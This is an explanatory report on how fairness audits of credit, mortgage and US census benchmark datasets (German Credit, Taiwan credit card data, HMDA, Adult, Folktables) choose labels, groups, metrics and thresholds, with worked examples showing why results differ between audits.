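# Fairness Audits on Public Credit, Mortgage and Census Datasets: Which Groups Are Measured and Why Results Differ

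## What a fairness audit of a prediction dataset measures

A fairness audit tests whether a prediction model treats groups of people equally. The model might predict whether a loan applicant will repay, whether a mortgage lender will approve an application, or whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. An auditor runs the model on records of real people, groups them by a characteristic such as sex, race or age, and compares the predictions and errors across groups. The result is usually one number, the gap between groups.

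Lenders seldom publish customer files, so researchers mostly use benchmark datasets, which are public tables of records shared for testing and comparing models. This report covers a few credit-scoring files, the US mortgage applications published under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA data), and extracts from US census surveys. Two audits of nominally the same table can report very different gaps between groups, even when neither auditor has made a mistake, because an audit involves a series of decisions that auditors make differently.

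### The choices in an audit

An auditor has to choose a file as well as a dataset, because one dataset name often covers several files. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) found this when they assembled 44 tabular datasets from fairness research for *Bias Begins with Data*. Bank Marketing, a Portuguese telemarketing record, comes as four files of different sizes, and German Credit has four entries in their collection, with 21 to 65 columns. Adult, a 1994 census extract, has 32,560 rows in their version, while Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, count 48,842, or 45,222 after cleaning. The table changes again when the auditor handles missing values by dropping the rows, dropping the column or filling in a typical value.

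The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as default, loan approval or income above $50,000. The auditor also decides which value counts as positive, and this choice changes some of the measures below. For a Taiwanese dataset of credit card customers, Le Quy and colleagues treat default as the positive class, whereas Hirzel and Feffer (2023), in *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification*, treat the absence of default as the favorable outcome.

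A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which law or human-rights texts forbid discrimination. An auditor can use only the attributes recorded in the dataset, and researchers disagree about which columns count as protected. For the credit card dataset, Le Quy and colleagues list sex, marital status and education, while Hirzel and Feffer list only sex.

The auditor then codes the groups. A group is all the people who share one value of the coded attribute. German Credit records age in years, and Hirzel and Feffer cut it at 26, so applicants aged 26 and over form the reference group. An auditor who cut it at 40 would be comparing different people. Race usually has more than two recorded values, but some corrective methods (changes to the data, the training or the decision threshold meant to shrink a gap) accept only attributes with two values. By default,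 the software of Simson and colleagues merges the values into a majority and a minority when it prepares data for such methods.

The auditor next trains a model on some of the records and measures gaps on the rest. The records are split at random, and in small datasets the split can change the measured gap considerably. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary neural network ten times on each dataset in *FFB*, their benchmark of corrective methods, varying the split and the random seed. On German Credit, which has 1,000 applicants, the gap in favorable predictions between age groups averaged 12.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 6.0. On Adult, which is about 45 times larger, the gap between men and women averaged 16.7 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

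Most of these models produce a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to set a threshold to turn the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, the model approves everyone who scores above 0.5. A cautious lender might prefer 0.8, and the same model would then approve fewer people in each group, though the percentage drop would probably differ between groups. The remaining choice is which fairness measure to use.

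### The measures, worked through one example

Suppose a model decides on 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 600 would repay, and the model approves 540 of them and 100 of the 400 who would not. In group B, 400 would repay, and the model approves 320 of them and 120 of the 600 who would not. The base rate, meaning the share of a group whose recorded label is positive (here, repayment), is 60% in group A and 40% in group B.

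Y is the label (1 if the person repays), Ŷ is the model's decision (1 if it approves) and G is the person's group. The bar in P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) means "among", so the expression is the share of people in group g whom the model approves.

That share is the *selection rate*, which is 64% (640/1,000) in group A and 44% (440/1,000) in group B. The *demographic parity difference* is the gap between the two rates, 20 percentage points. The *demographic parity ratio* is the lower rate divided by the higher, 0.44/0.64, or about 0.69. Equal treatment on these measures means a difference of 0 or a ratio of 1, regardless of who would actually have repaid.

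The *true positive rate*, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g), is the share of actual positives that the model predicts positive. Here it is the share of good payers who get a loan, which is 540/600 (90%) in group A and 320/400 (80%) in group B. The *equal opportunity difference* is the gap between these rates, here 10 percentage points. The *false positive rate*, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g), is the share of non-payers who get a loan, which is 100/400 (25%) in group A and 120/600 (20%) in group B, a gap of 5 percentage points. The *equalized odds difference* is the larger of the two gaps, here 10 percentage points.

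*Precision*, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = g), is the share of approved applicants who repay. It is 540/640, or 84.4%, in group A and 320/440, or 72.7%, in group B. So a loan to someone in group B is more likely to default, even though applicants in group B who would repay are less likely to be approved.

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Gap in points | Lower ÷ higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 64% | 44% | 20 | 0.69 |
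| True positive rate | 90% | 80% | 10 | 0.89 |
| False positive rate | 25% | 20% | 5 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 84.4% | 72.7% | 11.6 | 0.86 |

*Calibration* is a property of a model's scores. If R is the score, a model is calibrated by group when P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r for every score r and every group g. University of Toronto course slides use the example of a 40% score, where 40% of the people with that score should turn out positive. If 200 applicants in each group score 0.4, about 80 in each should repay. The counts in the earlier example don't show whether the model is calibrated, because they include decisions but not scores. A calibrated model can still have different precision for each group, because precision is calculated over everyone above the threshold, and one group's approved applicants may have higher scores than the other's.

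Some measures don't require the auditor to choose an arbitrary threshold. Le Quy and colleagues report the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. Han and colleagues report the area between the two groups' cumulative score distributions. A lender still has to choose a threshold, however, and the gap between the groups at that threshold may be larger or smaller than one would expect from the area.

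If the auditor in this example takes default as the positive label, some of the metrics change even though the model is the same. A positive prediction now means a refusal, and the true positive rate is the share of defaulters the model identifies, which is 300/400 (75%) in group A and 480/600 (80%) in group B. The equal opportunity difference falls from 10 points to 5. The demographic parity ratio falls from 0.69 to 0.64 because it now compares refusal rates of 36% and 56%. The demographic parity difference stays at 20 points and the equalized odds difference at 10.

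Some authors require a demographic parity ratio of at least 0.8, the "four-fifths rule", and Hirzel and Feffer note that values below it usually count as unfair. The example fails by that standard. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the user guide to Fairlearn, a software package for measuring such gaps, argues that using the rule this way is wrong in many settings. The rule comes from US federal employment law, where falling short of it is preliminary evidence of discrimination, and even there a court would want proof of a causal link. The objection seems right for credit data. A ratio also exaggerates small differences between low rates. For example, approval rates of 2% and 1% are one percentage point apart but have a ratio of 0.5.

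Fairlearn's documentation justifies demographic parity as a standard under either of two assumptions, that the data misrepresent the world or that they represent it accurately and the world is unjust. Where neither holds, equal selection rates may mean little. Equal rates can also hide careless selection. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) imagine a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other, an example Fairlearn's documentation reproduces. The carelessly chosen hires then do worse, and their group acquires a bad track record. Equalized odds and equal opportunity would expose the carelessness, but only if the label is a good measure of merit. The measures also conflict with one another when base rates differ, as they do here.

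### How software reports the gap

Published equalized odds figures are hard to compare because several formulas share the name. Fairlearn reports the larger of the two gaps by default and can also report their mean, 7.5 points in the example. Le Quy and colleagues add the two gaps, which gives 15 points out of a possible 200. The formula Simson and colleagues print under this name uses only the true positive rates, so it is the equal opportunity difference.

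AIF360, another widely used package, offers both the larger-gap version and an average that keeps the signs. The auditor names a privileged and an unprivileged group, and the software subtracts the privileged group's rates from the unprivileged group's. With A as the privileged group, the signed average in the example is −7.5 points. Signed gaps can cancel. The average would be zero if the model had approved 210 of the 600 non-payers in group B, because that group's false positive rate would then be 35%, 10 points above group A's, while its true positive rate would still be 10 points below.

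Fairlearn's equalized odds difference and equalized odds ratio can come from different error rates. Fairlearn compares the groups' true positive rates and false positive rates, then reports the larger of the two differences and the smaller of the two ratios. In the example, the smaller ratio is 0.80, for the false positive rates, but the larger difference is for the true positive rates.

With more than two groups, Fairlearn subtracts the smallest group rate from the largest. Adding a group C with a 50% approval rate to the example leaves the demographic parity difference at 20 points, but if group C's rate were 30%, the difference would be 34 points. The difference depends only on the highest and lowest rates, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell which groups they belong to. An auditor can also have Fairlearn compare group rates with the overall rate, which is 54% in the two-group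 example. The reported gap is then 10 points instead of 20.

The largest gap can depend on very few people. The example in Fairlearn's user guide has 18 records in three groups and an equalized odds difference of 1.0, the worst possible value. Only three records produce that result. One group has two people with a negative label, both predicted positive, so its false positive rate is 1. Another group has one person with a negative label, who was predicted negative, so its rate is 0.

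### The main datasets

The table lists the datasets that recur in this literature. The last three are tasks from Folktables, a software package and set of prediction tasks that Ding and colleagues built in 2021. Folktables uses ACS microdata, the public sample of individual responses to the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Row counts for these three and for the HMDA data come from Simson and colleagues, and the other counts come from Le Quy and colleagues.

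| Dataset | Year of data | Rows | Label | Protected attributes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1973–1975 | 1,000 | Good or bad credit | Age, foreign worker status; sex only unreliably |
| Credit card clients (Taiwan) | 2005 | 30,000 | Default on payment | Sex, age, marital status |
| HMDA data | Yearly | 2,000,000 in one prepared version | Loan approval | Sex, race, ethnicity; age in newer files |
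| Adult | 1994 | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race, age |
| KDD Census-Income | 1994–1995 | 299,285 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race, age |
| ACSIncome | 2018 | 1,664,500 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race, age |
| ACSEmployment | 2018 | 3,236,107 | Employment | Sex, race, age |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 2018 | 1,138,289 | Public health insurance | Sex, race, age |

### Testing a method and studying discrimination

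Researchers use these tables for two different purposes. Many want to test a corrective method, so they compare results with and without it on the same records, label and groups. Simson and colleagues ran seven corrective methods and a plain logistic regression on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with five random splits each, for a total of 5,440 models. They report each method's result as a change from the plain model. An artificial label does limited harm in this kind of comparison. Predicting who earned more than $50,000 in 1994 has no practical use, but researchers can still use the task to check whether a method does what its inventors intended.

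A test of a fairness method needs a gap to reduce. Han and colleagues therefore advise against the Folktables task of predicting whether someone has moved house, where the demographic parity difference between men and women was 0.2 points. Their advice against ACSEmployment is more doubtful, because a researcher testing a method for equalized odds would have a large gap to reduce. The demographic parity difference between men and women was only 0.6 points on that task, but the equalized odds gap was 10.8 points, with little variation between runs.

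Other researchers want to draw conclusions about a real market or population, for instance that lenders treat Black applicants worse than white applicants with similar finances. That requires records that represent the market and a label that measures the right thing. The worked example assumed that we know whether refused applicants would have repaid, which no lender knows. In the HMDA data the label is the lender's own decision, so a true positive rate of 90% means that the model reproduces 90% of the lenders' approvals. If the lenders discriminated, a model that copied their decisions perfectly would still have an equal opportunity difference of zero.

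A finding of discrimination also depends on comparing applicants in similar situations. Fairlearn gives the example of 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men were admitted at a higher rate than women overall. When the figures were separated by department, only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, and the general tendency slightly favored women. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to enter. A demographic parity difference computed over a whole mortgage file could reverse in the same way once the auditor separates applicants by income or loan size.

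The gap in a model's predictions describes the model, so anyone studying a population also has to look at the gap in the labels. Hirzel and Feffer computed the ratio of favorable outcomes between groups for 20 datasets, once on the recorded labels and once on the predictions of XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The two ratios followed similar trends across the datasets but did not always match.

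## Public credit-scoring datasets and the groups they can identify

German Credit is the credit dataset that fairness researchers use most. It covers 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. It doesn't include applicants whom the bank's clerks refused.

Each loan has a label and 20 attributes, including the borrower's checking account, savings, job, housing and age, and the length and purpose of the loan. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the label is whether the borrower complied with the contract ("good") or not ("bad"). Late payment can be enough to make a loan bad, so "bad" covers more than default. The loan amounts are transformed values that preserve the order of the real ones, and no record of the transformation survives.

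The file has 700 good loans and 300 bad ones because whoever drew the sample heavily oversampled bad loans. This affects selection rates, precision and calibration, but not true positive and false positive rates, which are calculated separately within the good and the bad loans. For example, a model that approves 90% of good borrowers and 30% of bad ones would approve 72% of this sample, but 87% of a portfolio in which 5% of loans were bad.

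The usual approval threshold of 0.5 also suits this dataset poorly. *German Credit dataset* (Hofmann, 1994) includes a cost matrix in which accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. If p is the probability that a borrower is good, approval has an expected cost of 5(1 − p) and refusal a cost of p. A lender with these costs should approve only when p is above 5/6, or about 0.83.

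### The combined field for sex and marital status

German Credit has no separate column for sex. One attribute combines sex with marital status, and in 2019 Ulrike Grömping of Beuth University of Applied Sciences in Berlin documented that the original list of its codes was wrong. That list (the University of Iowa hosts a copy) assigns each code to only one sex, which makes sex look easy to extract.

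| Code | Original meaning | Corrected meaning | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, divorced or separated | Man, divorced or separated | 50 |
| 2 | Woman, divorced, separated or married | Woman who is not single, or single man | 310 |
| 3 | Man, single | Man, married or widowed | 548 |
| 4 | Man, married or widowed | Woman, single | 92 |
| 5 | Woman, single | Not in use | 0 |

Code 2 covers both single men and women who are or have been married, and nothing else in the file separates them. The file therefore has at least 92 women, at least 598 men, and 310 people whose sex is unknown. Marital status can't be fully recovered either. The corrected list doesn't mention widows under any female category, so it is unclear how they were coded.

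South German Credit is a corrected version of the German Credit dataset, with the same 1,000 loans, accurate codes and some background on where the loans came from. It also fixes the foreign worker attribute, whose two values the original documentation had reversed. An auditor using the old codes would conclude that nearly all the borrowers were foreign workers, when fewer than 50 were.

### What the reported "sex gap" compares

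*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) describes the file as loans to 310 women and 690 men. These totals match the table if everyone with code 2 is counted as a woman and everyone else as a man, but code 2 includes an unknown number of single men, and the remaining 690 people include all 92 single women.

*Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) reports that women are 27% more likely than men to have a bad rating. With 300 bad loans and groups of 310 and 690, that means about 109 bad loans in the smaller group (35%) and 191 in the larger (28%). The difference of about 7 points is real, but it is between code 2 and the other codes. The 109 bad loans could belong mostly to the single men or mostly to the women in code 2, so the file can't be used to tell which sex repaid more reliably.

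Dropping code 2 leaves 92 single women and 598 men who are all married, widowed, divorced or separated, so comparing the two groups would mix the effect of sex with that of marital status.

The error spread partly through the literature on datasets. In their survey, Le Quy and colleagues split the combined field into separate columns for sex and marital status, and named sex as the protected attribute in all the studies they covered. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) found that 10 of 22 papers using German Credit reported extracting sex or gender. Their main sample ends in 2021, so some of those papers may predate the correction.

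Later authors don't have that excuse for using the sex column. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) list sex, foreign worker status and age as protected attributes. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a tool for finding bias in neural networks, uses age and sex. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) selects sex on legal grounds, citing the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Germany's equal treatment act, but legal protection doesn't make the column usable.

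*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) keeps sex and marital status together and compares "male single" borrowers, as the privileged group, with everyone else. In the original list, "male single" is code 3. If the paper used that code, its privileged group actually consists of married and widowed men, and single men are in the unprivileged group.

Mislabeled groups do little harm in a test of a corrective method, but they become a problem when a paper interprets the gap between the groups. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) studies whether a model gives the same weight to financial facts for men and women. It finds large differences on German Credit and connects them with lending that differed by gender in 1990s Germany, although the loans are from the 1970s and the two groups are not men and women.

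Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024) left German Credit out of their experiment in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe* because sex can't be retrieved from the data. They also looked for a replacement. It had to be an open tabular dataset about Europeans, and the data could be no more than 25 years old and had to include an outcome that is good or bad for the person. Only one dataset in a catalogue of over 200 met these criteria, and it covers grades at two Portuguese schools. This scarcity probably helps explain why German Credit is still in use.

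Age is the better choice for anyone who does use the file. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) divides borrowers at age 25. However, it misreads the label, describing the bad outcome as "credit denial" and noting higher denial rates among younger applicants, although nobody in the file was denied credit.

### What 1,000 records can support

Even with correctly coded groups, the file is too small for many of the comparisons that researchers make with it. If two groups have n₁ and n₂ people and rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the rates is roughly

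1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

Across all 1,000 records, the share of bad loans differs by about 7 percentage points between code 2 and the other codes. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

An audit of a trained model uses fewer records because it measures gaps only on held-out data. For example, *FairLint-DL* tests on 200 records. About 19% of borrowers are aged 25 or under, so a typical test set of that size has 38 of them, of whom perhaps 27 are good borrowers. If the model approves 80% of good borrowers in both age groups, the margin of error on the equal opportunity difference is about 17 points. Cross-validation, which holds out each record once, reduces the margin to about 8 points, ignoring the variation from retraining the model.

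The equalized odds difference has another weakness in small samples. It is the larger of two absolute gaps, so it is never negative, and chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel when the auditor averages several runs. Popoola and Sheppard report a mean of 21.0 points for an ordinary neural network on German Credit, with a standard deviation of 11.0 across five test sets. Each test set has 200 records, with about 22 bad loans in code 2 and 38 in the other codes. If a model approved half of the bad borrowers in both groups, there would be no true gap, but chance alone would still produce an average gap in false positive rates of about 11 points. The reported 21 points may well include a real difference, but much of it could be noise.

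Some analyses use even smaller groups. Cavus and Yardimci study recourse, the changes a refused applicant would have to make to get approved. Their German Credit test set has 14 refused people in the unprivileged group and 22 in the privileged group. An audit by foreign worker status would have fewer than ten foreign workers in a typical test set of 200.

Researchers can therefore use the file to check that a method runs, and perhaps to detect a very large gap between age groups, but not to reliably rank two corrective methods whose results differ by a few points.

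### Larger credit files

*findr* (2026) proposes an interpretable credit-scoring model, uses eight public credit datasets, and compares borrowers aged 25 or under with older ones. The table covers five of the datasets. The last column is calculated from the others, on the assumption that young borrowers default at each dataset's average rate.

| File | Records | Default rate | Aged 25 or under | Young defaulters, approximately |
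|---|---|---|---|---|
| South German Credit | 1,000 | 30.0% | 19.0% | 57 |
| Taiwan credit card clients | 30,000 | 22.1% | 12.9% | 860 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6.7% | 2.0% | 200 |
| UK Credit | 30,000 | 4.0% | 19.8% | 240 |
| Vehicle Car Loan | 233,154 | 21.7% | 22.8% | 11,600 |

Give Me Some Credit has five times as many records as the Taiwan file but only about a quarter as many young defaulters. An auditor who held out a quarter of the records would have about 50 young defaulters for estimating an error rate. Cavus and Yardimci set the age boundary at 35 in the same file, and moving the boundary this way gives larger groups but changes which age groups the audit compares.

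The low default rate also makes approval ratios uninformative. When so few people default, a model with a threshold of 0.5 will approve almost everyone, so the ratios will be close to 1. Cavus and Yardimci report ratios between 0.96 and 1.00 for Give Me Some Credit before any correction, but such ratios are possible even when refusal rates differ substantially. If a model refused 4% of younger applicants and 2% of older ones, the approval ratio would be 0.98, although younger applicants were twice as likely to be refused.

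The Taiwan file, whose label is whether a client defaulted, is the most useful of these for studying sex because it records sex in its own column. Cavus and Yardimci report ratios of 0.57 to 0.72 between women and men, depending on the model, and classify them as unfair. By their definition, a ratio of 0.57 means that women are approved 0.57 times as often as men. Even if a model approved every man, it would then refuse 43% of women, which is hard to believe when only 22% of clients default. More likely, the positive prediction is default, in which case the models predict default less often for women and the ratio favors them.

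FICO, the US credit-scoring company, released a dataset on home equity lines of credit, usually called HELOC. It has 23 features on people's credit histories and a label for good or bad repayment, but no sex, race or age. Cavus and Yardimci create groups from the age of a person's oldest credit account. People with at least 180 months of history are "mature" and the rest are "young", which would include a 60-year-old who first borrowed at 50.

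Length of credit history is also an ordinary input to a credit score. A gap between these two groups mostly reflects how heavily the model relies on that input, so reading it as age discrimination would be a mistake. If the positive prediction meant approval, the reported ratios, 1.65 to 1.78 before correction, would mean that people with short histories get approved far more often than people with long ones. As with Taiwan, the positive prediction is more likely the bad outcome.

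*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) adds data from a survey of individuals in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. These data offer a wider choice of groups, including gender, urban or rural location, education and country. The paper also constructs a "thin-file" group. The term normally means people with little credit history, but here it means the bottom quarter on an index of education, cellphone access and formal employment. The index may identify people whom lenders find hard to assess, but it doesn't measure their credit history.

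### Repayment is observed only for borrowers

A lender learns whether someone repays only after giving them credit. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, and it affects every file whose label is repayment, including German Credit and the Taiwan file. Popoola and Sheppard call it a limitation common to all financial modeling. Besides reducing the data available, a lender's past decisions can create or hide a gap between groups in the file.

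Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans. In each group, 500 people have strong finances, of whom 450 would repay, and 500 have weak finances, of whom 250 would repay. The groups are identical, and 700 people in each would repay. The lender accepts everyone in group A but only the people with strong finances in group B. The resulting file has 1,000 loans to group A, 70% of them repaid, and 500 loans to group B, 90% of them repaid, which makes group B look 20 points more reliable.

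Now consider two models. The first approves people with strong finances, whichever group they belong to. The second copies the lender's old rule.

| Model | Good payers approved, all applicants | True gap | Good payers approved, in the file | Gap in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule for both groups | A 64%, B 64% | 0 points | A 64%, B 100% | 36 points |
| Lender's old rule | A 100%, B 64% | 36 points | A 100%, B 100% | 0 points |

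An auditor who had only the file would reject the fair model and pass the discriminatory one. The file omits the people the old rule harmed, the 250 in group B who had weak finances but would have repaid. A larger file from the same lender would lead to the same wrong conclusion, with a smaller margin of error.

Real cases are usually less extreme, but the direction of the error is hard to guess without knowing whom the lender refused. If the German bank's clerks were stricter with young applicants in the 1970s, the young borrowers in the file are unusually reliable for their age, and the gap between age groups is smaller in the file than it was among all applicants.

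Audits of a bank's own loan portfolio are rare, and they have the same problem. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) uses consumer loans from a Romanian bank as well as German Credit. It tests how strongly each variable is associated with default. Age scored highest at 73.7, followed by marital status at 56.9. The score is the negative logarithm of a p-value, so both associations are very unlikely to be due to chance. But p-values shrink as the number of loans grows, and the scores don't show how much default rates differ between younger and older borrowers, or which group defaults more.

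The same paper rejects gender as a protected attribute because laws prohibit lenders from using it. That is a reason to keep gender out of the scoring model, but an auditor still needs it to check whether the model treats men and women differently. Other variables, such as occupation or income, can produce a gap even when the model excludes gender.

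## Census datasets for income, employment and public insurance

Census surveys don't have the selective labels problem, because people report their income, job and insurance whether or not a lender has ever accepted them. The newer census datasets are also far larger than most credit files. Their drawback is that labels such as earning more than $50,000 record a person's circumstances rather than a decision about them. A gap between groups in predicted income therefore reflects both inequality in the labor market and the model's errors, and a researcher has to assume a use for the prediction before calling it unfair.

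### How Adult was made

Adult has been used in fairness research longer than any other census dataset. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, counted more than 300 fairness papers that use it. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker, then at the computer company Silicon Graphics, donated it to the UCI repository in 1996. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), they wanted a benchmark for learning algorithms on socially relevant data. The records come from the March 1994 Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the US government uses to estimate unemployment.

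According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), Becker extracted records of people who were older than 16, worked at least some hours a week, had an income above $100 and had a survey weight above 1. A survey weight is roughly the number of people each respondent represents. The original documentation, which survives in a copy titled *uci census codebook*, reports that 23.93% of the labels are above $50,000 and lists 32,561 training records and 16,281 test records. Simson and colleagues' 32,560-row version is therefore probably the training set alone, minus one row that software mistook for column names.

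Adult records only whether each person earned more than $50,000, so researchers could not test another cutoff without finding the original survey answers. The source was hard to identify because the documentation calls it the "1994 Census database", which could be any of several Census Bureau products. Ding and colleagues used the documentation of a related dataset, KDD Census-Income, to trace it to the survey's annual supplement, which had more than 400 candidate variables for Adult's 15 columns. For each column, the researchers picked candidates and translated the codes. They then checked whether every person in Adult had an exact match in the survey on that variable and all the variables already matched.

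Thirteen columns matched exactly. Native country matched after they recoded Russia and Guyana as "unknown". No column matched the survey weight exactly, so they couldn't apply Becker's condition on it, and their reconstruction has 49,531 people, 689 more than the original. It also lists each person's income in dollars.

### The $50,000 cutoff

The median US income in 1994 was $26,000. Ding and colleagues found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A standard logistic regression trained on Adult was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. An auditor who compared only accuracy might conclude that the model worked best for Black people and women, the groups with lower incomes.

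Most of that accuracy comes from the cutoff. Predicting an income below $50,000 for everybody would be correct for 76% of all people, 88% of Black people and 89% of women. The logistic regression improves on this by 9 percentage points overall, but by less than 4 points for Black people and for women.

The cutoff also determines the gap between the groups' base rates. If F(c) is the share of a group with an income of c or less, the group's base rate at cutoff c is 1 − F(c), and the gap between groups A and B is F_B(c) − F_A(c). Suppose the median income is $30,000 in group A and $20,000 in group B, and log income is normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 0.7.

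| Cutoff | Group A above it | Group B above it | Gap in points | Lower ÷ higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 94.2% | 83.9% | 10.3 | 0.89 |
| $25,000 | 60.3% | 37.5% | 22.8 | 0.62 |
| $50,000 | 23.3% | 9.5% | 13.8 | 0.41 |

The difference is largest when the cutoff is near the middle of the income distribution and shrinks towards either end, but the ratio keeps falling as the cutoff rises. An auditor who raised the cutoff from $25,000 to $50,000 on the same data would find a smaller gap when measuring the difference and a larger gap when measuring the ratio.

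Ding and colleagues varied the income cutoff in their reconstructed data from $6,000 to $70,000. At each cutoff, they trained gradient boosted decision trees and compared results for men and women. Accuracy, the demographic parity difference and the equal opportunity difference all varied substantially with the cutoff. They concluded that the $50,000 cutoff often understates the broader picture.

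They then applied three corrective methods meant to equalize selection rates. Learning fair representations (LFR) re-encodes the data before training. Exponentiated gradient adds a fairness constraint during training. Threshold adjustment leaves the model unchanged and sets a separate decision threshold for each group. Equalizing selection rates reduced accuracy much more at cutoffs near $25,000 than near $50,000, so testing a method only on Adult can understate how much accuracy it would lose at a cutoff closer to a typical income. Exponentiated gradient also had a side effect, an equal opportunity difference that rose steadily with the cutoff. At the highest cutoffs, so few people had positive labels that the confidence intervals were too wide to compare the methods usefully.

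The rules for including people matter as much as the income cutoff. *Smallset Timelines* (2022), which presents a tool for documenting data preparation, tests both on 2015 data from California, Connecticut and Utah. With the usual requirements that people work and earn more than $100, the median income in the California sample is $36,000, and 43.8% of women are above it. Without those requirements, the sample includes people with little or no income, so the median drops to $22,500 and only 29.4% of women are above $36,000.

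The same experiment used a logistic regression trained under four combinations of cutoff and inclusion rules. The demographic parity difference between men and women changed significantly in California, but not in Connecticut or Utah. In Utah, the equal opportunity difference changed instead, between the $50,000 cutoff and the other three settings. A finding that the cutoff has no effect on one measure in one state therefore may not hold for other measures or states.

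Some researchers now vary the cutoff deliberately. In *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, a study of how anonymizing data affects fairness, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) vary it to separate the effect of anonymization from that of the balance of positive and negative labels.

### The five Folktables tasks

Ding and colleagues built Folktables to reduce the field's dependence on Adult. Folktables uses data from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year and is legally mandatory. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) reports about 1.98 million successful responses. The package can build each task for any of the 50 states or Puerto Rico and for any year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets per task.

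The table describes the national 2018 versions. "Constant" is the accuracy of always predicting the more common label, and the last two columns are for logistic regression and gradient boosted trees.

| Task | Positive label | People included | Records | Constant | Logistic | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Over 16, working at least 1 hour a week, income of at least $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
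| ACSEmployment | Employed | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Has public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute over 20 minutes | Over 16 and employed | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

The age limit in ACSMobility makes the task harder, since more than 90% of the whole population lives at the same address as a year earlier. Even so, logistic regression beats the constant prediction by only 0.1 points. A model that predicts "same address" for nearly everyone will show almost no gap between any two groups, which may explain the tiny gap that Han and colleagues found between men and women. A small gap on ACSMobility is therefore weak evidence that a model treats groups equally. ACSTravelTime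 has a more balanced label, because its 20-minute cutoff was the median commute in 2018, but it's also hard to predict.

ACSIncome is meant as a direct replacement for Adult, so it has nearly the same inclusion rules and the same $50,000 cutoff. Its ten attributes are age, sex, race, education, marital status, occupation, class of worker (such as private employee or self-employed), place of birth, relationship to the head of the household and weekly working hours. About 37% of its labels are positive, against 24% in Adult. The package lets users choose another cutoff. The copy described in Fairlearn's *ACSIncome* stores income as a number, so users have to set a cutoff to get a yes-or-no label.

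### What counts as employed

The positive label in ACSEmployment covers only civilians who were at work. Everyone else is negative, including retired people, students, people looking for work, members of the armed forces, and civilians who have a job but were on vacation or sick leave. Ceross and Zhu (2026) use an adapted version of the task in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* and point out that it doesn't compare employed people with unemployed ones. A false negative might be a worker whom the model mistook for a retiree, which doesn't obviously harm anyone.

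The conference version of Ding and colleagues' paper lists 2,320,013 records for ACSEmployment, and a later version lists 3,236,107, although both describe the same age limits. The travel task includes only employed people, so dividing its size by that of ACSEmployment gives an employment rate of about 62% in the conference version and 45% in the later one. The US rate for people aged 16 and over was about 60% in 2018, so the larger dataset almost certainly includes children whom the age limits should have removed.

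This affects the gap between groups, because a group with more children will have a lower base rate in the larger file even when adults in both groups are equally likely to work. Both versions of the file are in use. Simson and colleagues include the larger one in their collection, while *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) gives the size as 2.3 million. That paper tests a conjecture by Ding and colleagues that no corrective method beats threshold adjustment on these tasks. Both versions of the Ding paper print the same accuracies, so those in the table may not describe the larger file.

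### What public coverage means

The label in ACSPublicCoverage is easy to misread because the task looks more like a policy problem than the others do. Ding and colleagues excluded people aged 65 and over because nearly all of them are eligible for Medicare, the US program for older people. Among people under 65, public insurance mostly means Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes. About 30% of the remaining records have a positive label.

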